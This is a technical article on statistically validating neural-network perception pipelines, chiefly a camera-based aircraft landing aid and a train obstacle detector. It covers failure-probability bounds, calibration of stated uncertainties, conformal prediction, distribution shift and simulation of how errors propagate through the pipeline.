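# Statistical validation of neural perception pipelines when the input distribution is uncertain

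## The perception pipeline and the guarantee it needs

A perception pipeline is a chain of programs that turns raw sensor data into an estimate of some fact about the world, such as where an aircraft is relative to a runway. One of these programs is a neural estimator, a trained neural network that takes a single sensor input (usually an image) and returns a few numbers. Conventional software converts those numbers into the required quantity, and a filter smooths successive estimates before a pilot or a control computer uses them. Validating such a pipeline statistically means showing, from tests and simulations, that its final output has only a small probability of violating a stated requirement. Engineers cannot show this by inspection, because the network has millions of parameters that have no meaning individually, and nobody can list all the images it will receive.

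One such pipeline, a camera-based landing aid for small aircraft, has an unusually full public record. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Swiss company Daedalean studied it from September 2020 to September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes its design, flight tests and the statistical argument for its safety.

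### From runway image to guidance

The system's only external sensor is a forward-facing camera that takes six 12-megapixel images a second. A first network, the runway detector, finds runways in the image, and a tracker follows them from frame to frame. Once the pilot or the flight plan has specified a runway, the software crops the image around it, resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to a second network, the runway extractor. The extractor is the neural estimator whose errors matter most for guidance.

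The network estimates six numbers that describe how the runway looks in the image, rather than the aircraft's position itself: the two image coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's sidelines would meet; three angles that describe the tilt and spread of the runway's outline; and a distance in pixels that locates the threshold, the near end of the runway. Six is the minimum because the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) has six components. Balduzzi and colleagues rejected using the four runway corners because trees or weather can hide a corner, and because a small error in one corner changes the angle between the sidelines, on which the altitude estimate depends.

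Each set of six estimates comes with a covariance matrix, which gives the expected size of the errors and how strongly they are correlated. Four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, process every crop. The software averages their outputs, and any disagreement among them increases the stated uncertainty.

A fixed formula, the pose converter, then turns the six numbers into a pose. It needs the runway's width from an onboard database, because a wide runway far away can look the same in a single picture as a narrow one close by. After filtering, the system outputs the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its vertical and sideways deviation from the glide slope (the straight descent path), each with an uncertainty. Daedalean designed the system for daylight approaches to hard-surface runways, between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, with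 at least 4 kilometres of visibility and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon.

More recent designs keep the same general structure. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, went back to using corners and other known points on the runway. Their network outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate, and a numerical solver finds the pose that best fits the points, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.

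The filter in Daedalean's system is a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction. From the previous estimate and a model of how the aircraft moves, it predicts the present state and the variance of that prediction. It then moves the prediction part of the way towards the measurement: new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K is the prediction variance divided by the sum of the prediction and measurement variances. If the predicted altitude is 100 metres with a standard deviation of 4, and the measured altitude is 106 metres with a standard deviation of 8, then K = 16/(16 + 64) = 0.2 and the new estimate is 101.2 metres. Its standard deviation is about 3.6, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement. The filter repeats this cycle with every image. Daedalean uses an *extended* Kalman filter, which approximates the nonlinear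 relation between image and pose as linear at each step.

The weighting is accurate only if the variances are. As Valentin and colleagues note, the Kalman filter assumes Gaussian white noise of known variance, meaning that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and are independent from one measurement to the next. Daedalean's filter relies on the same assumption. But a network that processes nearly the same scene six times a second tends to make nearly the same error each time, and the filter's uncertainty estimate is then too small.

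### Failure probability and confidence

A guarantee about the output needs a requirement that each run either meets or misses. Let x stand for one complete run, here one approach: the runway, the weather, the light, the path the aircraft flies and every image the camera takes on the way. Let S(x) be a score for that run, for instance the largest error in the reported glide-slope angle, and let t be the largest score that the requirement allows. The input distribution p gives the frequency of each kind of approach in actual use. The failure probability is then

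f = P(S(x) > t), with x drawn from p.

Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, define it this way for industrial systems in general. They also allow the system itself to behave randomly, so f averages over both the inputs and the system's randomness.

In this definition, p contains more information than the operating limits do. The limits permit a sun 6 degrees above the horizon, but they don't specify whether that happens on one approach in ten or one in a thousand, and f depends on how often it happens. The unit used to count failures also matters. Daedalean's list of system requirements includes false runway detections per flight hour, the probability of missing a visible runway for more than a given number of seconds, and the probability that the output still counts as valid when the guidance error exceeds a limit. A failure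 rate per image is a much weaker guarantee than the same rate per approach. An approach lasts about 90 seconds, or 540 images, so a failure rate of one in a million images could mean up to one failed approach in about 1,850.

Nobody knows f exactly, but a test can give a bound on it with a confidence level attached, such as "with confidence 99%, fewer than 1 run in 10,000 fails". The 1 in 10,000 refers to the pipeline's future runs, while the 99% refers to the test. If many teams each drew their own random test runs and computed a bound by the same rule, at least 99% of them would get a bound that is true. The remaining 1% allows for test sets that, by chance, miss the situations in which the pipeline fails. The confidence level is usually written 1 − δ, so here δ is 0.01.

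### How many runs a direct test takes

The simplest case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. If each run fails with probability f, independently of the others, then the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−fn). That expression equals δ when f = ln(1/δ)/n. Had the true failure probability been any higher, a clean record would have had a probability below δ. A tester who sees no failures and declares

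f ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

is therefore wrong with probability at most δ.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, and the bound becomes 3/n. Showing a failure probability of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million failure-free runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same formula to ordinary software and gets three billion runs for a target of one in a billion. Reeb and colleagues give at least a million runs for one in a million, but that is a minimum, since a million failure-free runs support the claim with only 63% confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the requirement from 3 million runs to only 6.9 million, whereas a failure probability ten times smaller always requires ten times as many runs.

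When some runs do fail, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval. For k failures in n runs, its upper limit is the value of f at which a test would produce k or fewer failures with probability exactly δ. With k = 0 this is the zero-failure rule again. For a target of one failure in a million runs, it gives:

| Failures observed | Runs needed at 95% confidence | Runs needed at 99% confidence |
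|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 6.6 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 10.0 million |

Statisticians call the interval "exact" because it is computed from the binomial distribution itself, not a normal approximation. *CORE-RL* (2026), which bounds the failure rate of learned control policies, uses it because the interval's true coverage is at least the nominal level for every number of runs and every failure probability. As a result, the interval is often wider than necessary. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also uses it and describes it as maximally conservative.

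The common alternative is a normal approximation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses one to plan its test sizes. The interval is f̂ ± z√(f̂/n), where f̂ is the observed failure rate, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This works well enough when the data contain many failures. If the test produces no failures, f̂ is zero and the interval has zero width, even though the test has not proved that the system never fails.

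A planner should expect some failures even from a good system. A pipeline with a true failure rate of one in two million, half the one-in-a-million target, would complete 3 million runs without a failure only 22% of the time. For such a pipeline, the normal approximation gives a requirement of about 7.7 million runs. The planner also has to fix n in advance, because a tester who extends the campaign after each failure until the result is good enough gets more chances at a lucky result than the formula accounts for. An anytime-valid bound removes this restriction because it holds whenever the tester chooses to stop. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses one and reports that it increases the number of runs by only a small factor.

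### Testing the parts and simulating the whole

Three million approaches of 90 seconds each come to 75,000 hours of final approach, and strictly speaking the count restarts whenever the developer retrains the network. For some software, a proof can shorten the test. If it covers every input except a region of probability w, only that region needs sampling, and the number of runs falls by a factor of 1/w. Proofs are much harder to obtain for networks that process images. Valentin and colleagues observe that formal methods often need strong assumptions and scale badly to complex, high-dimensional problems.

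So developers usually test the network separately from the components that come after it. Testing the network requires real images with known answers, and a single approach supplies hundreds of them. The developer uses these images to measure the network's errors and fit an error model, a probability distribution from which a computer can draw new errors. The later components take numbers as input, so a computer can run them without images.

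Monte Carlo simulation combines these components to estimate the failure probability f. Each run draws an approach at random and works out, for each moment, the six numbers that a perfect network would output. It adds errors drawn from the error model, feeds the result through the converter and the filter, compares the output with the true pose and records whether the run met the requirement. After a large number n of runs, the fraction that failed is an estimate of f, with a typical relative error of 1/√(nf). For a failure probability of one in a million, an estimate good to about 10% needs 100 million runs. Balduzzi and colleagues say that simulating additional approaches takes almost no extra effort because no images are involved. Their own simulations, meant as an illustration, covered two approaches with up to 20 runs each, which is far too few to establish a failure probability for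 the landing system.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer should not skip the simulation and report only the network's accuracy. Their FAA-sponsored study examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centreline after touchdown. They hold that analysing the model in isolation is insufficient for safety-critical use, and that the safety argument has to connect the model's accuracy, robustness and data to hazards in the whole system. The landing aid supports their view, since an angular error that is harmless at one point of the approach can cause a large altitude error at another.

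The split has a cost, however. A simulation bounds the failure probability of the simulated pipeline, and the result carries over to the real one only under further assumptions:

- The samples are independent. *CORE-RL* resets its simulator to a fresh random state before every episode for this reason. Real test images are less obliging: the 540 frames of one approach share a runway, a sky and a sun, and they carry far less information than 540 frames from separate approaches.
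- The error model is correct. If the real network now and then makes a gross error that the fitted distribution lacks, no number of simulated runs will reveal it.
- The simulator is faithful. Simulated aircraft have to move as real ones do, and the simulated converter and filter have to behave like the installed software. If an autopilot flies on the guidance, the simulation must also reproduce the effect of each error on the images that follow.
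- The inputs match. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint study by Daedalean and the European aviation regulator, treat this as an essential prerequisite for guaranteed performance on unseen data. It is easy to violate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that developers often have a stock of existing test cases that does not follow the operating distribution, and Daedalean gathered its images at 14 airports for a system meant to work at many more.

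The confidence level accounts only for chance in the draw of the samples, not for any of this, so a 99% bound computed from a wrong error model is still wrong.

### When the inputs in use differ from the inputs in testing

Distribution shift is a difference between the input distribution in testing and the one in use. Often only the frequencies of situations change, while any given image still corresponds to the same true pose. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The FAA flight tests in Florida in March 2021 included an example. As the sun set during a series of approaches to one runway, the system locked on at shorter and shorter distances, though always more than 1 nautical mile out. On the final landing of the day, at another airport and in light far below the operating limits, it did not engage.

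A change in frequencies alone can make a bound badly wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipeline fails on one approach in a hundred at dusk and on one in a million by day. If dusk makes up 0.1% of the test approaches, the overall failure probability is about 1.1 in 100,000. If it makes up 5% of approaches in service, the probability is about 5 in 10,000, some 45 times higher, even though the software and the images at each hour are the same. A developer who knows the new frequencies can correct for them by giving the dusk results more weight, if the test set contains enough dusk approaches.

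The relation between the input and the truth can also change, and reweighting cannot correct for that. On one approach in the same flight tests, the system slightly underestimated both the distance to the runway and the altitude above it because the runway width in the database was slightly off. Distance and altitude scale with the width, so an entry 10% too small makes both estimates 10% too small. Their ratio barely changes, so the glide-slope angle stayed within its corridor of 0.3 degrees. The images were ordinary and the network had processed them correctly, so no check on the images could have exposed the fault. It showed up when the estimates were compared with GPS.

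## Bounding the neural estimator's error from test data

The network's average error on test images is easy to compute. But the error model has to hold for all the images the network will receive in service, and nobody can measure the average error on those directly.

### Complexity bounds and evaluation bounds

A generalization bound limits the gap between these two averages to less than some tolerance ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample.

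One way to get ε is to derive it from how the network was trained. A network that could have fitted almost any data may have memorised its training images, in which case a low training error is little evidence that it will be accurate on new images. Complexity bounds therefore grow with the variety of functions that the training could have produced, and for deep networks they are usually too weak to use. Each of the four networks in the landing aid has about 2.25 million parameters, while Daedalean had some 200,000 annotated real images. With so many more parameters than images, the classical bounds often exceed the largest possible error. Newer bounds use the fact that trained networks can be compressed, or their weights changed slightly, with little effect on their output. Even so, one that Balduzzi and colleagues cite guarantees an accuracy of only about 5% for an image classifier whose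 measured accuracy is 65%.

The alternative is to evaluate the network on images not used in its development, without analyzing its internals. Its errors on fresh random images are random draws from a single distribution, so ordinary sampling statistics apply however many parameters the network has. These evaluation bounds can be tight, but they need a lot of data and do not explain why the network works. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend evaluation bounds for the numerical guarantee and complexity bounds for checking overfitting during development, but they carried out only the evaluation.

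### Checking the stated uncertainties

An error of half a degree may be large for a nearby runway but small for one on the horizon. To put errors from all images on one scale, Balduzzi and colleagues divide each error by the network's predicted standard deviation, which gives the normalized error. For example, if the predicted standard deviation is 0.4 degrees and the error is 0.6 degrees, the normalized error is 1.5. When the predicted uncertainties are right and the errors are Gaussian, each of the six normalized errors follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

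The six errors are also correlated, so there is a joint check. Write γ for the six true values, γ̂ for the estimates and Σ for the stated covariance matrix. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

d = (γ̂ − γ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (γ̂ − γ).

If the errors were uncorrelated, d would be the sum of the six squared normalized errors; Σ⁻¹ adjusts that sum for the correlations. If the uncertainties are right, d follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of six independent squared standard normal variables. Its mean is 6.

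Daedalean's histograms were close to the bell curve, but too narrow. On validation images the standard deviations of the normalized errors lay between 0.51 and 0.73, so the stated uncertainties were about 1.4 to 2 times too large. In the joint check, the distances for the four-network ensemble also clustered well below where the chi-squared distribution puts them, whereas those for a single network fitted it well on validation images. The excess uncertainty therefore came from the term that measures disagreement among the four networks. Balduzzi and colleagues had expected this term to be too small, since networks of the same design should agree too much, and they suspect some instability in the models. Overstated uncertainty lowers the weight K in the Kalman filter, which then relies on its motion model more than it should.

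The normal distribution fitted worst in the extreme quantiles, which contain the rarest and largest errors. These errors are the most likely to cause a failure, because a filter can average out many moderate errors.

Balduzzi and colleagues judged the fit by eye and say a full assessment should also use quantitative methods. *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, describes a suitable test that averages d over S test images. For a six-number output, S times this average follows a chi-squared distribution with 6S degrees of freedom if the stated uncertainties are right. With 2,000 independent images and a 1% false-alarm rate, the average should fall between 5.80 and 6.20. A lower average means the stated uncertainty is too large, and a higher one means it is too small or the estimates are biased.

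### From a sample mean to a guarantee

Suppose that one of the normalized errors is normally distributed with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean of n independent errors is then also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. The probability that it lies within ε of μ is erf(ε√n/(√2·σ)), where erf is the error function, a standard way of writing the area under a bell curve. Setting this probability equal to 1 − δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of the interval:

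ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n.

Balduzzi and colleagues set n to one million. They want all their statements to hold together with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁷. There are twelve of them, a mean and a variance for each of six outputs, so each gets δ = 10⁻⁷/12. Nobody knows σ, but ε grows with σ, so a value that is too high only makes the interval wider. They assume that σ is below 5, far above anything they observed. Then erf⁻¹(1 − δ) is about 4.07 and ε is about 0.029. A similar calculation with a chi-squared distribution bounds the variance. The results, all in units of the stated standard deviation, are:

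| Network output | Observed mean | Observed standard deviation | Interval for true mean | Interval for true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.2843 | 0.5696 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.370 to 0.739 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.0879 | 0.7104 | 0.059 to 0.117 | 0.554 to 0.845 |
| Inclination angle | 0.0729 | 0.5824 | 0.044 to 0.102 | 0.375 to 0.740 |
| Left-right angle | 0.0242 | 0.6455 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.464 to 0.789 |
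| Bisector angle | −0.0008 | 0.5057 | −0.030 to 0.028 | 0.230 to 0.678 |
| Threshold distance | −0.1104 | 0.7306 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.581 to 0.863 |

These intervals limit the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, so they limit the size of individual errors only if the errors are normally distributed. At the worst allowed values for the horizontal vanishing point, a mean of 0.313 and a standard deviation of 0.739, a normal distribution puts about 3 errors in 10 million beyond four stated standard deviations. Without the assumption of normality, the same mean and standard deviation allow up to 4% of errors beyond that point. The difference depends entirely on the shape of the tail, where the fit was poorest.

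The million test images were hypothetical. Balduzzi and colleagues say they assumed that number "optimistically" for their example and took the means and standard deviations from validation data. The six validation sets held about 2,000 images each, or about 12,000 in total. With n = 12,000, the half-width would be 0.26 instead of 0.029.

Daedalean had not annotated a test set because the system was still in its design phase. Validation data are a weaker substitute because developers use them to compare candidate networks and keep the best one, whose score is then partly luck. If the list of candidates is fixed in advance, correcting for this selection widens the interval only slightly. With 100 candidates, δ becomes δ/100 and the half-width rises from 0.029 to 0.032.

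Collecting a million real images at six frames per second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view. A trained annotator needs roughly 20 seconds per image, so Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that labeling them would take a team of 20 about six weeks. A camera running at 30 frames per second would cut the flying to 9 hours, but the images would vary less. The 46 hours contain only about 1,850 approaches of 90 seconds each, yet the formula treats every frame as independent.

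The table also leaves out one runway. The network's errors on it were clearly biased, most likely for lack of training data, and Balduzzi and colleagues removed it because it would have skewed their later simulations by shifting the predicted glide slope vertically. Including it could also have changed the table substantially. To take invented figures, a runway that supplied 5% of the images and had a mean normalized error of 2 would move the overall mean by 0.1, more than three times the half-width.

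Removing the runway is understandable in a demonstration of method, but it breaks the guarantee. The formula holds for a random sample that the tester keeps whole. If the tester sees the results and then drops a runway where the network did badly, the remaining sample represents only runways where the network does well, and a pilot cannot know in advance whether the next runway is one of them.

### Bounds that need no bell curve

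Hoeffding's inequality replaces normality with a much weaker condition, that every error lies between two known limits a and b. For n independent errors with sample mean m and true mean μ,

P(|m − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives ε = (b − a) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Normalized errors are unbounded, but a tester can clip them to the range from −5 to 5. Then b − a is 10, and with the same n and δ as in the table the half-width is 0.031. The normal assumption gave 0.029, so it barely tightened the bound on the mean. The two figures are close because values between −5 and 5 can't have a standard deviation above 5, the value Balduzzi and colleagues assumed. After clipping, the bound no longer reflects how far an error falls outside this range.

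The inequality also applies to proportions, where a = 0 and b = 1. Walker and colleagues use it to calculate the number of images a calibration test needs, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). Estimating the share of errors within one stated standard deviation (68% for a normal distribution) to within 2 percentage points, at 99% confidence, takes about 6,600 images. Chebyshev's inequality, a cruder alternative they also give, requires 54,400. For rare events, however, Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound. If a million independent images contained no gross errors, its upper bound on the gross error rate would still be 0.3% at the δ used in the table, while the zero-failure rule gives 0.002%.

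All of this concerns averages. When the engineer needs a limit on the next single error, split conformal prediction provides one without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. It works as follows:

1. Set aside n images that the training did not use, the calibration set.
2. Compute a score for each, such as the absolute normalized error, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α and let q be the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
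4. For a new image, report the estimate plus or minus q times the stated standard deviation.

This interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α if the new image is drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration images. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the joint ranking, so it ranks k-th or lower with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

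For example, with 19 calibration images and a miss rate of 10%, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-largest score. If the two largest scores are 1.7 and 2.6, q is 1.7. When the network reports an angle of 12 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval runs from 11.15 to 12.85 degrees. The method also corrects overstated uncertainties. For the bisector angle, whose normalized errors have a standard deviation of only 0.51, a 95% interval would need a q of about 1 instead of the textbook 1.96.

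Very small miss rates still require many calibration images. If n is below 1/α − 1, k is larger than n and no finite interval qualifies, so a miss rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 images.

The 90% in the example is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. A set of 19 images has an 8% chance of producing an interval that covers less than 80% of cases. To get a confidence level for the set actually drawn, a tester has to choose a higher k, using the same binomial calculation as the Clopper-Pearson interval. With 29 calibration images and q equal to the largest score, the chance that the true coverage is below 90% is under 5%. Variants with reweighted scores or state-dependent limits handle shifted inputs and closed-loop control.

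### Bad regions behind a good average

A guarantee that holds on average over the input distribution can fail completely in part of it. If 5% of the images are taken at dusk, an interval can have 95% coverage and still miss the true value for every dusk image.

Daedalean's measurements contain a milder case. At one point during training, its engineers recorded how often the error was smaller than the stated standard deviation on each validation set, which should be about 68% of the time.

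| Validation set | Vertical vanishing point | Left-right angle | Bisector angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 73% | 78% | 84% |
| Synthetic images | 88% | 87% | 84% |
| Buochs, unseen approaches | 81% | 77% | 82% |
| Florida, unseen approaches | 54% | 75% | 88% |
| Brno, unseen approaches | 23% | 42% | 96% |
| Runways absent from training | 23% | 22% | 78% |
| Average of the six sets | 57% | 64% | 85% |

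For the left-right angle, the average of 64% looks like good calibration only because overconfidence on some test sets offsets excess caution on four others. On runways that the network had never seen, the figure is 22%. The network was far too confident there, and also less accurate, with the median error rising from 0.4 to 1.7 degrees. This is a particular problem for the left-right angle because the altitude estimate is sensitive to it at long range. The network was also overconfident at Brno, where the figure is 42%, even though the training data included other approaches to that runway.

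One remedy is to compute a separate bound for each region. Conformal prediction can do this directly by computing a separate q for each group of images the tester defines beforehand, such as each range of distances. Walker and colleagues propose a more systematic method for Bayesian neural networks, which have probability distributions in place of fixed weights. It first locates the input regions that contain data, then tests the calibration within each one. It separated well-calibrated regions from badly calibrated ones, but only on two small problems with a single number as input.

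Images are a much harder case. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the landing aid's position parameters into 1,000 cells and found training or validation data in about 700. The empty cells correspond to dangerous flight situations, such as a steep approach far off to one side. Checking calibration across the whole grid at 6,600 images per cell would take 6.6 million images, before any division by weather or runway type. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag about ten in every thousand well-calibrated cells. Using smaller cells doesn't solve the problem either, because for continuous inputs no distribution-free method can guarantee coverage at every input and still give usefully narrow intervals.

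### Testing an obstacle detector

Cells defined by distance or weather are human categories, and a network may group its inputs differently. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) build a test around this objection in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. A missed obstacle is a hazard, while a false alarm only stops the train. They accept a 4% miss rate per network because their design combines three units of two channels each and lets the train continue only if all three units agree. They calculate that the whole detector then has less than one hazardous failure per 10 million hours, provided that the channels fail independently.

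The simplest test treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on n random obstacle images, measures the share p̂ that the network misses, and adds a margin of 1/(2n) + z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 3.09 for 99.9% confidence. For a miss rate near 4% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, this takes 367,702 images. Peleska and colleagues regard the arithmetic as sound but the sampling as hard to defend. Images of a dozen different obstacles may look varied to a person but still exercise the same few paths through the network.

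Their preferred test therefore starts by analyzing the trained network to sort images into equivalence classes. Two images are in the same class if a chain of straight steps through the space of possible images connects them without changing the network's classification. The tester then draws random images in batches, each large enough to include every known class of error at least once, and computes the upper limit on the miss rate from the variation between batches.

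In a worked example, Peleska and colleagues assume ten types of obstacle, at most two at a time, which makes 55 combinations. With three classes per combination, there are 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false alarms, each with a probability of about 0.00012. Seeing every class at least once, an instance of the coupon collector's problem, takes 52,617 images on average. In their simulations, a batch of 90,000 was always enough. With five batches (450,000 images) and an observed miss rate of 2%, the upper limit is about 2.1%.

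The test also has to allow for classes that nobody has found yet. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposed estimating the probability of such classes from the coupon collector's problem. Peleska and colleagues now simulate it instead. They add an imaginary class and lower its probability until one of the five batches misses it, which happens at about 1 in 100,000. That criterion has no confidence level, but the zero-failure rule provides one. If 450,000 fresh images reveal no new class, then with 99.9% confidence the undiscovered classes together have a probability below 1.5 in 100,000.

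Peleska and colleagues assumed both the error rates and the number of classes rather than deriving them from a real network, because there was no public collection of railway obstacle images when they wrote. The result depends heavily on the number of classes. With ten times as many classes, each a tenth as likely, the average number of images needed to cover every class would rise from about 53,000 to about 716,000 per batch.

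## Carrying error bounds through the pipeline by simulation

The intervals for the landing aid bound errors in the image, such as a vanishing point that is a few pixels off. A pilot needs to know how far off the altitude or glide-slope angle can be, which also depends on where the aircraft is, the pose converter and the filter. Balduzzi and colleagues work out these altitude and angle errors by simulation.

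### Simulating an approach without images

The pose converter uses a formula A to turn the six image parameters γ into a pose. The inverse, A⁻¹, turns any pose into the six parameters that a perfect network would output for the image. For a randomly drawn approach with true pose pₜ at time step t, the simulator computes the true image parameters γₜ = A⁻¹(pₜ) and adds an error εₜ drawn from the error model. It runs the converter and the filter on the sums γₜ + εₜ in time order and compares each estimated pose p̂ₜ with pₜ. It then repeats the process with new errors and new approaches.

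The simulation needs no images, because the error model replaces the network, the only component that uses them. Extra runs therefore take almost no computing time. If one time step takes 10 microseconds (an assumed figure), a single processor core can simulate a million approaches of 540 frames each in an hour and a half.

The intervals apply to normalized errors, so the simulator has to multiply each normalized error by the network's predicted standard deviation to get an error in pixels or degrees. The simulation has no images to run the network on, so the developer also has to model that standard deviation. Balduzzi and colleagues expect it to depend mostly on the aircraft's pose when image conditions are normal, since a distant runway is harder to measure than a near one. A model based on pose alone would not account for the effects of fog or poor light.

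Researchers on automated driving use the same method. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the perceived scene as the true scene plus an error, which can be noise, bounded bias or sudden random jumps. The normal distributions for the landing aid cover noise and a constant bias but not jumps, such as when the detector loses the runway. A simulator can add jumps as separate events. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) injects errors into an object-detection stage with set probabilities and records the resulting localization errors in thirty 200-second runs per scenario.

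### Where small image errors become large position errors

Before running any simulation, an engineer can ask how strongly the converter amplifies errors. The answer is the Jacobian, a six-by-six table of the rates

Jᵢⱼ = ∂Aᵢ/∂γⱼ,

each of which gives the change in pose component i per unit of error in image parameter j. For small errors, the pose error is approximately Jε, and a covariance matrix Σ for the image parameters becomes JΣJᵀ for the pose. Because A is not linear, J changes with the position of the aircraft.

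Balduzzi and colleagues calculated these rates for distance, altitude, glide slope and lateral deviation. They covered distances from 500 metres to 3 kilometres and glide slopes from 2.5 to 8 degrees, with the aircraft parallel to a runway 30 metres wide. Most combinations turned out to be robust, and within 1 kilometre of the runway, on the centreline, all but the lateral deviation (which they do not mention for this case) were very robust. They found four exceptions:

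- Altitude is sensitive to the left-right angle when the aircraft is far away and high.
- Distance is sensitive to the left-right angle at medium range and far off to one side.
- Distance is sensitive to the bisector angle at medium range and low altitude.
- Lateral deviation is sensitive to the left-right angle far off to one side.

The altitude case can be worked out by hand. Suppose the aircraft is on the extended centreline at height h, flying parallel to a level runway of width w. If ψ is the angle between the runway's sidelines in the image, then tan(ψ/2) = w/(2h). Differentiating shows that a small error Δψ, in radians, changes the altitude estimate by about (h²/w + w/4) · Δψ, so the effect grows roughly with the square of h. For a runway 30 metres wide, an error of one degree shifts the altitude estimate by about 2 metres at a height of 60 metres, 23 metres at 200 and 93 metres at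 400. The network's median error in this angle was 1.7 degrees on runways not in its training data, which gives an altitude error of roughly 40 metres at a height of 200 metres.

The linear approximation also misses a bias in the altitude estimate. At 400 metres, reading the angle one degree too small makes the estimate 121 metres too high, while reading it one degree too large makes it only 76 metres too low. Angle errors that average zero therefore produce altitude estimates that are too high on average. A simulation captures this bias because it uses the exact formula.

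Recent landing systems nevertheless use the linear approximation in flight to give the filter an uncertainty for each estimate. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) linearizes the camera projection around the estimated pose to convert the uncertainty of points on the runway into an uncertainty of the pose. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) also carries image uncertainty through to the position, which an extended Kalman filter can use as a measurement. The conditions in which an estimate is most fragile depend on the design, so a new choice of image parameters needs a new sensitivity analysis. Daedalean's altitude estimate is most fragile far from the runway and at high altitude, whereas Valentin and colleagues, who compute the pose from runway points, report that their calculation becomes sensitive to small image errors at low altitude.

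Where one network feeds another, there may be no usable formula for how uncertainty carries through. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN*, Péron, Calafiura and colleagues (2025) studied software that reconstructs the tracks of particles in a collider. One network discards unlikely connections between detector signals, and a second scores the rest. The variance after the second network depends on functions that can't be written down, so the team ran the networks 100 times with random parts switched off. About half of the second network's uncertainty came from the first, yet the share of particles that the whole pipeline reconstructed varied by only about 0.05%. Uncertainty in the middle of a pipeline can therefore be a poor guide to uncertainty at the end. But that share is an average over tens of thousands of particles, and individual tracks may vary much more, which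 matters for a landing requirement because it applies to each landing approach.

### Three filters on two approaches

Balduzzi and colleagues simulated two approaches, both starting 3 kilometres out. The straight one descends at 3 degrees. The curved one swings about 200 metres to the side twice, and its glide slope varies between 4.5 and 5.5 degrees. For each approach, they compared three treatments of the simulated network outputs, with a single run and with 20 runs.

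With no filter, the six image parameters had little bias and fairly small errors, but the poses calculated from them were noisy. Altitude and lateral deviation were fairly accurate on the straight approach and very inaccurate on the curved one, although the error model was the same. The geometry above accounts for part of this difference. At 3 kilometres, the aircraft is about 260 metres up on a 5-degree slope and about 160 metres up on a 3-degree slope, so the altitude is nearly three times as sensitive to the angle between the sidelines on the steeper slope.

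The next treatment was a Hull moving average over two seconds (12 frames). A plain moving average lags behind a changing quantity. The Hull version reduces this lag by doubling a weighted average over the most recent second, subtracting the average over the full two seconds, and smoothing the result. It reduced the noise without visible lag, but still produced some outliers in glide slope, altitude and distance on the curved approach. The Kalman filter, which also uses a model of the aircraft's motion, reduced the noise greatly and left no large outliers on either approach.

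The comparison is only an illustration, because 20 runs without an outlier show, at 95% confidence, only that the probability of an outlier in a run on that path is below 15%. The simulation also drew the errors independently from frame to frame, which makes any averaging filter look better than it is. The comparison left out the filter's stated uncertainty, which a full analysis would have to check against the actual errors.

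Filtering does not remove a constant bias. For the horizontal vanishing point, the normalized error has a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.57. Averaging 12 independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.16 but leaves the mean at 0.28. After filtering, uncertainty about the mean can therefore matter more than uncertainty about the spread.

### Why the measured values are not enough

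A simulation needs one value for each mean and standard deviation in the error model. Using the measured values gives a best guess at the failure probability, but the true probability may be much higher, because the test data only show that the true means and standard deviations lie somewhere in the intervals.

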